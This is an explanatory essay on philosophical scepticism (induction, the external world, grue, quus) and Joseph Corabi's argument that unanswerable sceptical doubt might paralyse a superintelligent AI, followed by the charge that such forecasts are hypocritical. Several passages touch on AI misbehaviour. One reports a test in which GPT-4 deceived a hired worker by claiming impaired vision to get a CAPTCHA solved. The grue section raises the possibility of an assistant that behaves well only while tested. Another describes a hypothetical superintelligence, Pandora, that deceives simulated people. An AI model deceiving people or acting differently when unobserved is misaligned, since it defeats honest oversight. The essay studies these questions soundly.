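# Using unsolved sceptical problems in arguments about AI: the charge of hypocrisy and the replies to it

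## Sceptical problems and why they matter to predictions about AI

In philosophy, a sceptical problem is an argument that we have no justification for a whole class of beliefs, such as beliefs about the future or about the external world, meaning everything outside a person's own mind. Philosophers have worked on some of these arguments for centuries without agreeing on what, if anything, is wrong with them. Engineers and weather forecasters mostly ignore them, but a few writers have used them as premises in arguments that predict what artificial intelligence will do.

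The clearest example is the philosopher Joseph Corabi's argument, in *Superintelligent AI and Skepticism* (2021), that a superintelligent AI, one whose intellect far exceeds any human's, might get stuck on sceptical problems that its intelligence could not help it solve. He argued that it might therefore fail to act, which would be good news for anyone who fears that it will destroy humanity. Corabi discussed the idea again in a 2025 interview with Robert Lawrence Kuhn, Closer To Truth's *Joseph Corabi on Whether Superintelligent AI Could Defeat Itself*.

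This forecast concerns a machine that nobody has observed, so the forecaster has to reason from experience of other things, such as how people cope with doubt and how reasoning systems work. But the best-known sceptical problem is why experience should guide expectations at all. If doubts of that kind are what would stop the machine, the forecaster is using experience to predict that doubts about experience will stop it. The forecaster seems to rely on a method while treating its justification as an open question. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the sceptical problems are and which parts of a forecast they affect.

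### Hume's problem of induction

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, bread has nourished people so far, so the next loaf will too. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of a book he published in 1748, Hume asked what reasoning leads from the first claim to the second. He granted that everyone makes this inference, but he could not find an argument for it.

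The step seems to need a premise, roughly that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this premise the Uniformity Principle and presents Hume's case against it as a dilemma. Hume recognised two kinds of argument and held that neither can establish the principle.

A demonstrative argument, the kind found in geometry, proves a claim by showing that its denial is a contradiction. But supposing that the course of nature changes involves no contradiction. Hume could conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June, or of something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow but tastes of salt. So no demonstrative argument can prove that the course of nature will stay the same.

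A probable argument, in Hume's vocabulary, draws on experience. It is circular to argue that nature will go on being uniform because it has been uniform so far, since that inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes the principle it is supposed to support. If neither kind of argument works, no reasoning justifies a conclusion about the loaf on the table from the loaves already eaten.

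Turning this into scepticism requires one more premise, that an inference without such a chain of reasoning behind it has no justification. Philosophers dispute that premise, and some scholars doubt that Hume held it. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim about how the mind actually gets from past to future. Hume himself went on trusting experience, out of what he called custom. Still, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most readers through history have taken the argument as a case for scepticism about induction, and discussions of AI use it that way.

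Hume asked why past experience should extend "to future times, and to other objects". People tend to remember the part about time, but the part about other objects matters a good deal for predictions about machines. Someone who has eaten only one baker's bread and expects another baker's to be as nourishing is going beyond what experience has covered, even if both loaves were baked this morning. Hume pointed out that eggs look as alike as anything does, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same because of that. People learn from long experience which similarities they can rely on, so the same dilemma arises again.

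### The external world

Hume's dilemma takes a person's observations for granted and concerns what can be inferred from them. Other sceptical arguments are about whether the observations themselves can be trusted. These usually rely on a sceptical scenario, which Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, defines as a possible situation in which everything might appear as it does now while most beliefs in some broad area would be false. The standard example is the brain in a vat. Scientists keep a brain alive and stimulate it with a computer, so that it has the experiences of a normal person moving about the world, although nothing it seems to perceive is real.

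The sceptic then argues that someone who believes there is a table in the room has justification for that belief only if she also has justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis. That second justification would have to come from pure reflection or from experience. According to the sceptic, pure reflection gives her no reason to reject the hypothesis, and neither does experience, because the hypothesis predicts exactly the experiences she has. If she kicks the table to check, for example, the computer makes her feel a sore toe. The sceptic concludes that she has no justification for rejecting the hypothesis, and therefore none for believing in the table.

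This is a much stronger claim than the familiar remark that nobody can be completely certain of anything. Huemer explicitly sets aside the sceptic who points only to some tiny chance of error. The sceptic worth arguing with holds that ordinary beliefs about tables are not even reasonable. (Huemer thinks that this sceptic is wrong, and that the vat hypothesis explains ordinary experience very badly.)

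### Grue and quus

Even if somebody answered Hume and showed that the future will resemble the past, it would still be unclear what to expect, because the future could resemble the past in many different respects. This is an instance of underdetermination, the general point that any finite body of evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and has been examined before some time *t*, or if it is blue and has not been examined before *t*. Let *t* be the start of 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, and it is also grue because it was examined before 2030. The records therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

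The definition of grue doesn't require any stone to change colour, though readers often picture this happening at midnight. In *Goodman's original definition of grue*, Chow collects Goodman's exact wordings and points out that they depend on when someone examines a stone. If all emeralds were grue, those first examined before the date would be green and those first examined after it would be blue. Goodman also discussed a variant with the year 2000 as its date. Emeralds are still green after that date, which refutes the variant but not the same hypothesis with a later date, and one can always choose a later date.

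The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why "grue" cannot be rejected just because its definition mentions a time. The companion word "bleen" describes things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so no feature of grammar or definition separates the good predicates from the bad. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions in the past. Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argued that this answer is inadequate too.

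Saul Kripke published a related puzzle in 1982, drawing on the later writings of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer, given what she has always meant by "plus", is 5. In the past, the sceptic suggests, she meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
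x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done has the same answer on either function, and she never told herself in advance that 68 + 57 makes 125. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying that a person has only ever given herself "a finite number of examples" of the function. The sceptic therefore asks what makes it true that she meant plus.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* warns against reading this as grue with numbers. Kripke's sceptic grants that the woman remembers everything and calculates perfectly. He objects that nothing about her, past or present, settles which function she meant, so there is nothing for her to remember. Grue is a puzzle about which of two patterns the evidence supports, whereas quus, on the usual reading, is a puzzle about whether there is any fact about which function she meant. Hannah Ginsborg, one critic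 of this reading, argues in the collection Claudine Verheggen edited for the fortieth anniversary of Kripke's book that the problem is whether the woman can know that 125 is the right way to go on.

### What "unresolved" means

These problems are unresolved in the sense that philosophers have proposed many answers but none that most of them accept.

Philosophers disagree about how to respond to Hume's problem of induction. Some look for an argument from pure reflection that Hume missed, while others argue that the circularity in the probable argument is less damaging than it looks. Others accept Hume's dilemma but deny that justification needs the kind of argument he was looking for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a significant number think that Hume was right and that the problem is insoluble.

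Philosophers have also proposed many responses to scepticism about the external world. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions, including which of these responses is strongest. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists six options, including the abductive response (a real world is the best explanation of experience), the dogmatist one (experience justifies beliefs directly, without first ruling out being a brain in a vat) and the contextualist one (the standard for "knowing" something varies with the conversation). An annotated bibliography on grue already had more than 300 entries in 1994, and the literature is still growing. Verheggen writes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that many of the issues Kripke raised remain "as unresolved as they were" when he introduced them.

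One of the existing answers may still be correct, because disagreement among philosophers does not prove that no answer exists. Hume's dilemma concludes that no argument for the Uniformity Principle is possible, but philosophers dispute whether the dilemma is sound and whether justification needs such an argument. So a person can consistently call induction an unresolved problem and believe that inductive inferences are justified. She can even favour a particular explanation of why they are, as long as she does not present it as settled.

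### The inferences behind a forecast

Predictions about how an AI system will behave depend on several inferences that people normally make without noticing. Suppose a company tests a bookkeeping assistant for a month. The assistant never alters an invoice without asking first, and the company predicts that it will behave the same way for customers. The table lists the steps that such a prediction may involve and the sceptical problem that bears on each.

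| Inference | In the example | Problem that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| From records to facts | The logs show no unauthorised changes, so there were none | Induction (logs like these have been accurate before); the external world (a brain in a vat would read the same logs) |
| From tests to use | It asked first in every test, so it will ask first at a customer's office | Induction, across time and circumstances; grue |
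| From past systems to new ones | Earlier versions asked first, so the next version will | Induction, across objects; grue |
| From behaviour to a rule | It always asks first, so it follows the rule "ask first" | Grue, for which rule the evidence supports; quus, for whether any fact settles the rule |

The step from records to facts is easy to overlook because it concerns the past. Hume treated it as the same kind of reasoning as prediction. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him, and a traveller who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. Both infer something they can't observe from an object in front of them, relying on past experience of how letters and watches come about. Nobody at the company watched every test as it ran, so its engineers make a similar inference when they use the logs to work out what happened.

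Grue matters most when we predict an AI's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests, because there the unwelcome alternative is easy to construct. "Asks first during tests, and stops asking afterwards" fits a month of clean results exactly as well as "asks first". The philosopher Marcus Arvan has used both grue and quus to attack the evidence that AI systems are safe.

Inferring from past systems to new ones extends experience to what Hume called "other objects", and there are also ordinary reasons, unrelated to scepticism, to be cautious about doing so. Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, argue that objects under intentional control are typically less predictable than others, and that induction will become less useful as more of the universe comes under such control. If they are right, past machines may be a poor guide to future ones. But their claim is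 about how one kind of object behaves and can be checked against the record, whereas Hume's doubt applies just as much to ordinary objects such as bread.

Corabi's forecast depends above all on this extension to other objects. There are no superintelligent machines to test or observe, so Corabi starts from human beings, who manage to act even though they cannot answer the sceptic. Corabi attributes this to quirks of human psychology and suggests that a superintelligent machine may lack them.

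## The argument that sceptical doubt could paralyse a superintelligent AI

Without those quirks, a machine that could not answer the sceptic might not act at all. Corabi claimed only that this may happen, and he granted that the worry about AI destroying humanity has some merit.

### The premises

Corabi's abstract states the argument in a couple of sentences, so the five premises in the table are a reconstruction. In the abstract, he leaves implicit the premises that nobody has solved the sceptical problems and that a mind with neither an answer nor the human quirks may fail to act.

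| Premise | Kind | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has solved the sceptical problems | Philosophical | Whether any of the existing answers is correct |
| Greater intelligence may not solve them | Mixed | The structure of the sceptic's arguments; the record of what greater intelligence has solved |
| People act anyway because of idiosyncrasies in their psychology | Mainly empirical | How human beings form beliefs and make decisions |
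| A superintelligent AI may lack those idiosyncrasies | Empirical | How its developers build and train it |
| A mind with neither an answer nor the idiosyncrasies may not act | Mixed | Whether action requires belief; how a machine's doubts affect its behaviour |

The middle column matters because the charge of hypocrisy is aimed at the empirical premises, which rest on experience. The charge is weaker against a philosophical premise, because someone can conclude that no existing answer to Hume works by examining the answers, without predicting anything.

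Corabi returned to the argument in a talk at MindFest 2025, "A Collapsing Superintelligent AI?", and discussed it there with Kuhn. The conversation, Closer To Truth's *Joseph Corabi* (2025), came out on 16 May and runs for an hour and twenty minutes, though it also takes in mind uploading and whether hell has a logical justification. Another interview has the title Closer To Truth's *Joseph Corabi on a Collapsing Superintelligence*. (In a separate paper, *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* (2017), he argued that conflicts between its goals might also leave such a machine unable to act.)

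In its summary of the talk, Closer To Truth attributes the human ability to get past sceptical challenges to "evolved psychology". The wording is the broadcaster's, but it raises a difficulty that "idiosyncrasies" does not. An idiosyncrasy could be an accident, and there would be no particular reason to expect a machine to share it. If people's indifference to sceptical doubt evolved, it presumably did so because animals that hesitated over whether a predator was real left fewer descendants. Similarly, developers train AI systems on tasks and keep the versions that complete them, so a version that stalled over sceptical doubts would score badly and its developers would change it.

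A defender of Corabi could reply that training removes only the hesitations that show up during training. A system might take sceptical problems seriously only after it had become far more intelligent than anything its developers tested. That is possible, but the forecast then depends on a change that no training run would have revealed, and the forecaster needs some reason to expect it.

### The ancient objection that a sceptic could not act

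Ancient Greek philosophers argued about whether a thoroughgoing sceptic could act. The objection that one could not was called *apraxia*, or inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* describes the two most common objections to the sceptics. One was that they contradict themselves, for instance by claiming to know that knowledge is impossible. The other concerned what would happen to anyone who tried to live by scepticism.

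The usual target was the Pyrrhonists, who suspended judgement about how things really are because they held that every appearance is opposed by another of equal weight. The fullest surviving account of their position comes from Sextus Empiricus, himself a Pyrrhonist. Grgić (2016), in *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*, quotes his report of the critics' argument. They said that life consists of choosing some things and avoiding others, so a person who does neither stays "fixed like some vegetable". They also imagined a tyrant ordering the sceptic to do something unspeakable. Whether she obeys or refuses and dies, she has preferred one thing to another, and the critics took this to show that she believes something about good and bad.

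The ancient critics meant to refute the sceptics, arguing that people who ate and walked about were either not suspending judgement or being inconsistent. Corabi reasons in the opposite direction, starting with a mind that takes the doubts seriously and has no way past them, and inferring that it may do nothing. He has no superintelligent machine to observe, whereas the ancient critics could see whether living sceptics moved.

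Both arguments need some principle that connects believing with acting. According to the 2010 chapter *Scepticism and action*, the ancient versions mostly used a Stoic one. In the Stoic account, a person receives impressions, some of which present an action as one to be done. She can assent to an impression, which means holding it true, or withhold assent. Assenting to a practical impression is the same thing as having the impulse to act, and the action follows unless something outside her prevents it. A person who never assents therefore never has the impulse, and so does not act.

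The sceptics replied that people can act without beliefs about how things are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) explains, they variously described themselves as following the plausible, the convincing or the way things appear. Each falls short of such a belief but was supposed to be enough to guide behaviour. Sextus listed four sources of guidance: people's natural ability to perceive and think, feelings such as the hunger that drives them to food, the laws and customs they inherit, and the skills they learn from others.

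Grgić points out two gaps in this reply. First, a Pyrrhonist can't help it if a room appears hot to her, but moving somewhere cooler seems to take a further decision. Second, appearances can conflict. She may feel hungry and see a sandwich in front of her, while an argument that there is no external world also seems sound to her. Sextus's list does not obviously tell her which appearance to follow. In practice, most people would eat the sandwich. A machine that never gets hungry and is extremely good at following arguments might be less likely to, which is perhaps the best support for Corabi's suspicion that intelligence could make the problem worse.

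*Scepticisme, apraxia et rationalité* examines a milder version of the objection, that a sceptic cannot perform the rational actions proper to a human being. She might still eat when hungry and pull her hand out of the fire, as an animal would. This version would be enough for Corabi's argument if the danger from AI comes from long-range planning. A machine that only reacted to its inputs would be unlikely to carry out a plan to take over the world, though it could still do damage.

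### Whether a machine would need something to carry it past doubt

Hume thought that nobody could live as the Pyrrhonists recommended, because "nature is always too strong for principle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from the complaint that scepticism is incoherent. A position can be coherent even if no human being can stick to it. Hume's remark supports Corabi's premise that people keep acting because their doubts fade when they stop doing philosophy, whether or not anyone has answered them.

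But the word "idiosyncrasies" also suggests that carrying on without an answer to the sceptic is peculiar to human beings, and that a more purely rational mind would not tend to do so. Dogmatists reject this, since they hold that experience justifies beliefs directly. If they are right, people who ignore the sceptic are behaving reasonably, and a superintelligent machine could do the same for the same reason. So the psychological premise combines an empirical claim about what people do with a philosophical claim that doing it departs from reason.

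Sextus's list can be used to check what a machine might lack. An AI system takes in and processes data, which roughly corresponds to perceiving and thinking. Training gives it skills, and both its training data and its instructions can convey customs. But it has no obvious counterpart to hunger, a feeling that pushes an animal to act whatever it thinks about the external world.

Whether a machine needs a substitute for hunger to keep it acting despite sceptical doubt depends on how it works. A thermostat switches on the heating when its sensor reads below a set temperature, and doubt cannot delay it because it has no beliefs. A far more sophisticated AI system could also act without delay if its program picks some action at every step, whatever it has concluded about philosophy. But a designer could instead build a system that must certify each belief as justified before acting on it. Such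 a system might well get stuck, because it would have to solve Hume's problem first. Corabi's argument assumes a machine designed more like the second kind, whose verdict on whether a belief is justified controls whether it acts. The Stoic theory of assent made a similar assumption about people.

Another difficulty is that sceptical doubt would lead to paralysis only if the machine did nothing by default. The sceptic's arguments undermine the belief that pressing a button will have good effects, but they equally undermine the belief that leaving it alone will. The woman facing the tyrant was in this position, since refusing was as much a choice as obeying. A machine that found no justification for any expectation would have no more reason to keep still than to move, so what it did next would depend on its defaults. It might halt, repeat its last action or choose at random. Some philosophers,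 however, think that even a thoroughly uncertain agent has reasons to favour one option, because some options do better if the sceptic is wrong.

### Whether greater intelligence would help

Corabi's argument works only if a mind much cleverer than ours would also fail to solve sceptical problems. After what has happened in mathematics, centuries of failure by able philosophers are a poor reason to think it would. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that within a few months AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

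*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had put to a model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of the computing that an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription provides. A more capable reasoner can evidently solve problems that people have failed to solve for a very long time, so the age of Hume's problem is weak evidence that a superintelligent machine could not solve it.

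A better reason for Corabi's premise concerns what a solution would have to be like. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Of OpenAI's results, 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 more had needed repairs. How quickly people found the faulty proofs also shows how well the shared standard works. djbinder notes that a theorem, once proven, "stays proven". Mathematicians can do all this without answering the sceptic, because they take their axioms and rules of inference for granted and ask what follows.

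The sceptic questions the starting points themselves. If a superintelligent AI wrote a thousand-page defence of induction, every step would still be either demonstrative or drawn from experience, so Hume's dilemma would apply. The dilemma concerns kinds of argument, regardless of the arguer's ability. Similarly, the proof that no one can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge applies even to a superintelligent geometer.

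More data would not resolve doubt about the external world either, because the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis fits every observation equally well. A more intelligent mind might still be better at judging which hypothesis best explains the observations, and Huemer thinks the vat hypothesis is the worse explanation.

Hume's dilemma is less well established than the theorem about angles, however, because philosophers dispute both the dilemma and the step from it to scepticism. If the dilemma is sound, a superintelligent machine could not find a non-circular argument from experience. But it might find a convincing reason to think that the dilemma is unsound, or that justification never needed such an argument. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar 2016) recommends separating the unsolved problems created by progress in AI that we can rationally expect to solve from the others. By that test,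 an answer to Hume on his own terms looks hopeless, but it is much harder to rule out an explanation of what is wrong with those terms.

The machine would also need only an answer that satisfies it, even a mistaken one, rather than one that most philosophers accept. Many philosophers have an answer that satisfies them. To stay paralysed, the machine would have to reject every answer that human philosophers have accepted, along with any new ones it could think of. It might do this if its standards were far stricter than theirs, but intelligence alone would not obviously give it such standards.

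### Attempts to dissolve the problem

Some philosophers try to show that the sceptic's scenario is less threatening than it looks, so that a machine would not have to rule it out. David Chalmers does this for simulated worlds in his book *Reality+* (2022). He is responding to an argument that he traces to Descartes and that Schneider quotes in *Illusory world skepticism*. It says that we do not know that we are not in a virtual world, and nothing in a virtual world is real, so we do not know that anything is real. Chalmers accepts that we cannot know we are outside a simulation, but he denies that things in a simulation are unreal. In the film *The Matrix* a child says that there is no spoon, and Chalmers thinks the child should have said that there is a digital one. On his view, someone who learned that she lived in a simulation would learn something surprising about what spoons are made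 of, but most of her beliefs about spoons would still be true.

Schneider agrees that simulated objects are real in this sense but thinks the sceptic has a reply. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora who builds a simulated world to deceive the people in it. Pandora gives it laws of nature unlike the real ones, a made-up history and a religion she invented. The spoons in this world may be real digital spoons, but its inhabitants are wrong about their past and about the laws that hold outside it. Schneider contrasts Pandora's world with simulations whose designers aim at accuracy, such as climate models. She thinks an architect's intent to deceive people on a large scale makes a world illusory, even if the objects in it are real.

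She also argues that, given the simulation argument, the chance that our world is illusory may be below ten percent but is not negligible. According to that argument, if civilisations survive long enough to simulate worlds like ours, and want to, then we are more likely than not in a simulation. She suspects that the most advanced civilisations consist of superintelligent AIs, so an AI would be the most likely creator of such a simulation. She adds that AI systems are hard to align with anyone's wishes and sometimes deceive people. In a test she cites, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision.

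Schneider seems right that Chalmers's argument protects beliefs about which objects exist but leaves beliefs about history and distant places open to doubt. For a machine, those doubts might be the pressing ones, because its developers can put it in a test environment with invented emails and customers, and it would have ordinary reasons to wonder whether they had. Chalmers's argument does not help with induction either. Even if the world is digital and the bread in it is real digital bread, we would still face Hume's question of why we should expect the next loaf to nourish anyone.

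Another attempt starts from what it takes to have thoughts. *a country of geniuses in a data centre*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this approach without endorsing it and associates it especially with the philosopher James Conant. If a demon conjured Descartes into being in an empty void, with false memories of friends and a fireside, the sceptic would say he was mistaken about nearly everything. On this approach, he has no beliefs to be mistaken about, because he would have to represent a fire to be wrong about it, and a being so cut off from the world doesn't represent anything.

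The essay gives two accounts of why a Descartes alone in the demon's void could not think. Robert Brandom holds that thoughts get their content from a social practice of giving and asking for reasons, and this Descartes has nobody to talk to. John McDowell holds that thought depends on being able to perceive and act successfully, which this Descartes has never been able to do. Both accounts allow that machines could think. If either is correct, a machine that has thoughts can conclude that it is not in the demon's void.

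That would be a gain, but the essay concedes that a reasoner might then begin to doubt whether it has thoughts, and a machine might have more cause for that doubt than a person. The argument also works only against deception that has been total from the start. If a machine had dealt with the real world for a year before someone moved it into a simulation, it would have acquired its thoughts in the normal way, but most of its beliefs about its current surroundings could be false.

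### From paralysis to safety

Even if every premise has something going for it, the comfort to be had from the argument depends on how likely they are to hold together. If a machine freezes only when it has no answer and lacks the human quirks, then:

P(freezes) = P(no answer) × P(no quirks, given no answer) × P(freezes, given neither)

Setting each factor at 0.8 gives 0.512, or about even odds, and setting each at 0.5 gives 0.125. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how quickly a forecast becomes doubtful when it depends on several plausible steps. Low odds don't undermine Corabi's conclusion, since he claims only that the fear of destruction may be overstated, and a one-in-eight chance of paralysis would reduce the danger somewhat.

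The calculation covers one machine, but the fear is that any superintelligent machine might prove destructive. If ten systems each had an independent 0.9 chance of freezing, the chance that all ten froze would be only about 0.35. The chances might not be independent, because every superintelligent machine would face the same sceptical problems, and if intelligence itself led to paralysis, the machines would tend to freeze together. But whether a machine has something that lets it act despite doubt depends partly on its developers, who would notice that an expensive system had stopped working and would try to fix it.

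The argument also depends on timing. A system that learns by acting, or that helps to design its successors, has to keep acting while it becomes more intelligent. Sceptical doubts would protect people only if they took hold after the system became intelligent enough to be troubled by them but before it did anything irreversible.

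## What the charge of hypocrisy says

Judgements about what developers would notice, or how fast a system might become more intelligent, come from experience. So does the forecast that doubt may paralyse a superintelligent machine, although one of its premises is that nobody has explained why experience should guide expectations. A critic can turn this into an argument:

1. The forecast rests on inductive inferences, for example from how people cope with doubt to how a machine might.
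2. One premise of the forecast is that nobody has solved the problem of induction.
3. Anyone who treats the problem of induction as unsolved may not use inductive inferences to support a conclusion.
4. So the forecaster may not use the inferences that support the forecast.
5. So the forecaster has given us no reason to believe it.

Corabi does not mention this objection in his abstract, and the five steps are a reconstruction of what a critic would say. The same steps work for other sceptical problems. If the machine is supposed to be stopped by scepticism about the external world, the critic can replace "induction" with "perception", because the forecaster learned about people and computers by looking and listening.

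A forecaster could avoid step 1 by choosing a doubt that doesn't affect his own reasoning. Doubt about whether anything is morally right or wrong would qualify, since predicting what a machine will do requires no moral premises. But a machine that no longer believed in moral truths could still carry out whatever task its developers set, so the forecaster would have little reason left to expect paralysis.

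A critic might defend the remaining step, step 3, by saying that the forecaster does not live by the doubt he professes, that he assumes what is in dispute, or that his conclusion would destroy the evidence for it. An answer to one of these accusations may not answer the others.

### Cleanthes and Philo

Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, contains a famous version of the accusation of personal inconsistency. Three friends discuss what human reason can establish about God. One of them, Philo, argues that our senses deceive us and that we cannot explain even what holds a stone together, so we should not trust our reasoning about the origin of worlds. Cleanthes answers that they will learn how sincere Philo is when the company breaks up and they see "whether you go out at the door or the window". His choice will show whether he really doubts that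 a fall would hurt him.

Philo admits that a sceptic has to act, live and talk like other people. He says the only reason the sceptic needs to give for this is "the absolute necessity he lies under of so doing". Philosophising is not necessary in the same way, and Philo says the sceptic does it partly for pleasure. But he adds that philosophy is only a more regular and methodical version of the reasoning everyone uses in daily life.

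Philo's leaving by the door does not refute his argument, whether or not his excuse is a good one. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and neither condition depends on who is speaking. A doctor who smokes may be a hypocrite when she tells a patient that smoking causes cancer, but her claim is still true. Logicians call the mistake of rejecting an argument because the speaker doesn't act on it *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". If Philo had made his case in an unsigned letter, readers could have assessed the reasoning just as well without knowing how he behaved.

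A speaker's conduct matters when we have only the speaker's word to go on, because insincerity is then a reason not to believe it. Conduct can also be evidence when the claim is about conduct, as when Cleanthes says that nobody could keep up total scepticism, or show it in his behaviour, for more than a few hours. If Philo left by the door, that would support Cleanthes's claim. It would also support Corabi's premise that human beings act in spite of unanswered doubts, so the behaviour that was meant to embarrass Philo can serve as evidence for the paralysis argument.

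Someone who calls Hume's problem of induction unsolved has not said that he doubts the next loaf of bread will nourish him. Similarly, a physicist can say that nobody has reconciled gravity with quantum mechanics without doubting that apples fall. So the way the forecaster lives may be consistent with what he professes.

Cleanthes then makes a better complaint, about selective doubt. He says that sceptics accept Newton's explanation of the rainbow and Copernicus's account of the earth's motion because they find the evidence good, but reject theological conclusions on the general ground that human reason is weak, without examining the particular evidence. He calls this "unequal conduct" and takes it as proof of prejudice.

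The forecaster may also look hypocritical, since he relies on induction to predict what the machine will do but treats induction as an unsolved problem when he describes what the machine will get stuck on. This would be unfair if he claimed that the machine's inductive inferences were worse than his own. But Corabi claims only that a machine may respond to the problem differently from a person, which can be true even if both have equally good reasons for their predictions.

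Philo defends selective doubt by saying that people can check their reasoning about trade, morals and politics against common sense and experience at every moment, but cannot do this in theology. His defence would be awkward for the forecaster, because a forecast about a mind that nobody has built is more like theology in this respect. This is a reasonable worry about thin evidence, but it has nothing to do with hypocrisy, and it applies equally to forecasts that a superintelligent machine will destroy us.

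### Two kinds of circular argument

A critic may set aside the forecaster's sincerity and say that he argues in a circle. In the simplest kind of circular argument, the conclusion is also one of the premises. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls this logical circularity, and other philosophers call it premise circularity. "The witness is honest, therefore the witness is honest" is valid, since the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, but it gives no one a reason to believe that the witness is honest.

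Alston was more interested in a less obvious kind. Suppose someone wants to show that sense perception is reliable and decides to check its record. She collects a large sample of beliefs that people have formed by looking and listening, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. She finds that 97% of them were true and argues as follows:

At time 1, someone formed the perceptual belief that *p*, and *p* was true. At time 2, someone formed the perceptual belief that *q*, and *q* was true. The same holds for the other beliefs in the sample. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

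The conclusion does not appear among the premises, but she had to look out of the window to find out whether there was a goldfinch. A camera would not have freed her from relying on the senses, because someone has to look at the photographs. Arguing that perception must be reliable because it lets us make successful predictions has the same problem, since someone has to look to see whether the predictions came true. Her argument is epistemically circular because she gets its premises only by trusting the source whose reliability she is trying to establish.

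Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, deduction and induction are basic. An argument for the reliability of induction relies on induction in the step from premises to conclusion, as did the probable argument that Hume rejected.

The paralysis forecast is not circular in either sense. It is not premise-circular, because its premises do not include the claim that a machine may freeze. It is not epistemically circular, because only an argument for the reliability of a method can be, and the forecast is about a machine. Similarly, meteorologists who use induction to predict rain are not arguing in a circle, because they are not trying to prove that induction works.

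The critic can still complain that the forecaster presupposes that induction is reliable while admitting that nobody has established this. Whether this is a fault depends on what "presupposes" means.

### What the use of a method presupposes

It could mean that the method actually has to be reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, in which a driver called Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge shows, although she has no idea whether it is reliable. Because the gauge is accurate, she will not run out of petrol by trusting it. Similarly, a forecast based on induction is trustworthy only if induction is reliable in cases of that kind. Induction can be reliable even if nobody has proved that it is, so this requirement is consistent with the premise that nobody has solved Hume's problem.

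"Presupposes" could also mean that the person using the method must be justified in using it. Alston points out that being justified in a belief is different from justifying it. He may have good reason to think a colleague is angry from how the man looks and talks, yet be unable to say which features of his manner show it. He similarly proposes that someone who bases a belief on how things appear to her senses is justified in holding it if she has no overriding reason against it. She does not first have to establish that her senses are reliable.

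A sceptic would reject that principle and any similar one for induction. If the sceptic is right, no forecast is justified, including the forecaster's. But the premise of the paralysis argument is only that the problem is unresolved, and the forecaster can accept that without conceding that the sceptic is right.

On the most demanding reading, anyone who uses induction must be able to answer the sceptic about induction. This requirement does conflict with the premise, since a forecaster who says that nobody has an answer can hardly claim to have one that settles the matter. He might have an answer that satisfies him, but the critic will say that a disputed answer is not enough. So step 3 of the charge follows only on this reading, and the critic has to explain why using a method should require so much.

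### The case for requiring an answer

The critic can begin by showing what happens if we require less. Suppose Roxanne wants to find out whether her fuel gauge is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", concludes from this that the tank is full, and notes that the reading matched the level in the tank. After doing this on many days, with many different readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never compared it with anything else.

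If knowledge requires only that beliefs come from reliable processes, she now knows the gauge is reliable, because reading a dial, trusting an accurate gauge and generalising from a large sample are all reliable processes. Vogel thinks she has not learned this, and most readers will agree. Richard Fumerton has the same objection to using perception to vindicate perception or induction to vindicate induction, and calls it "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity".

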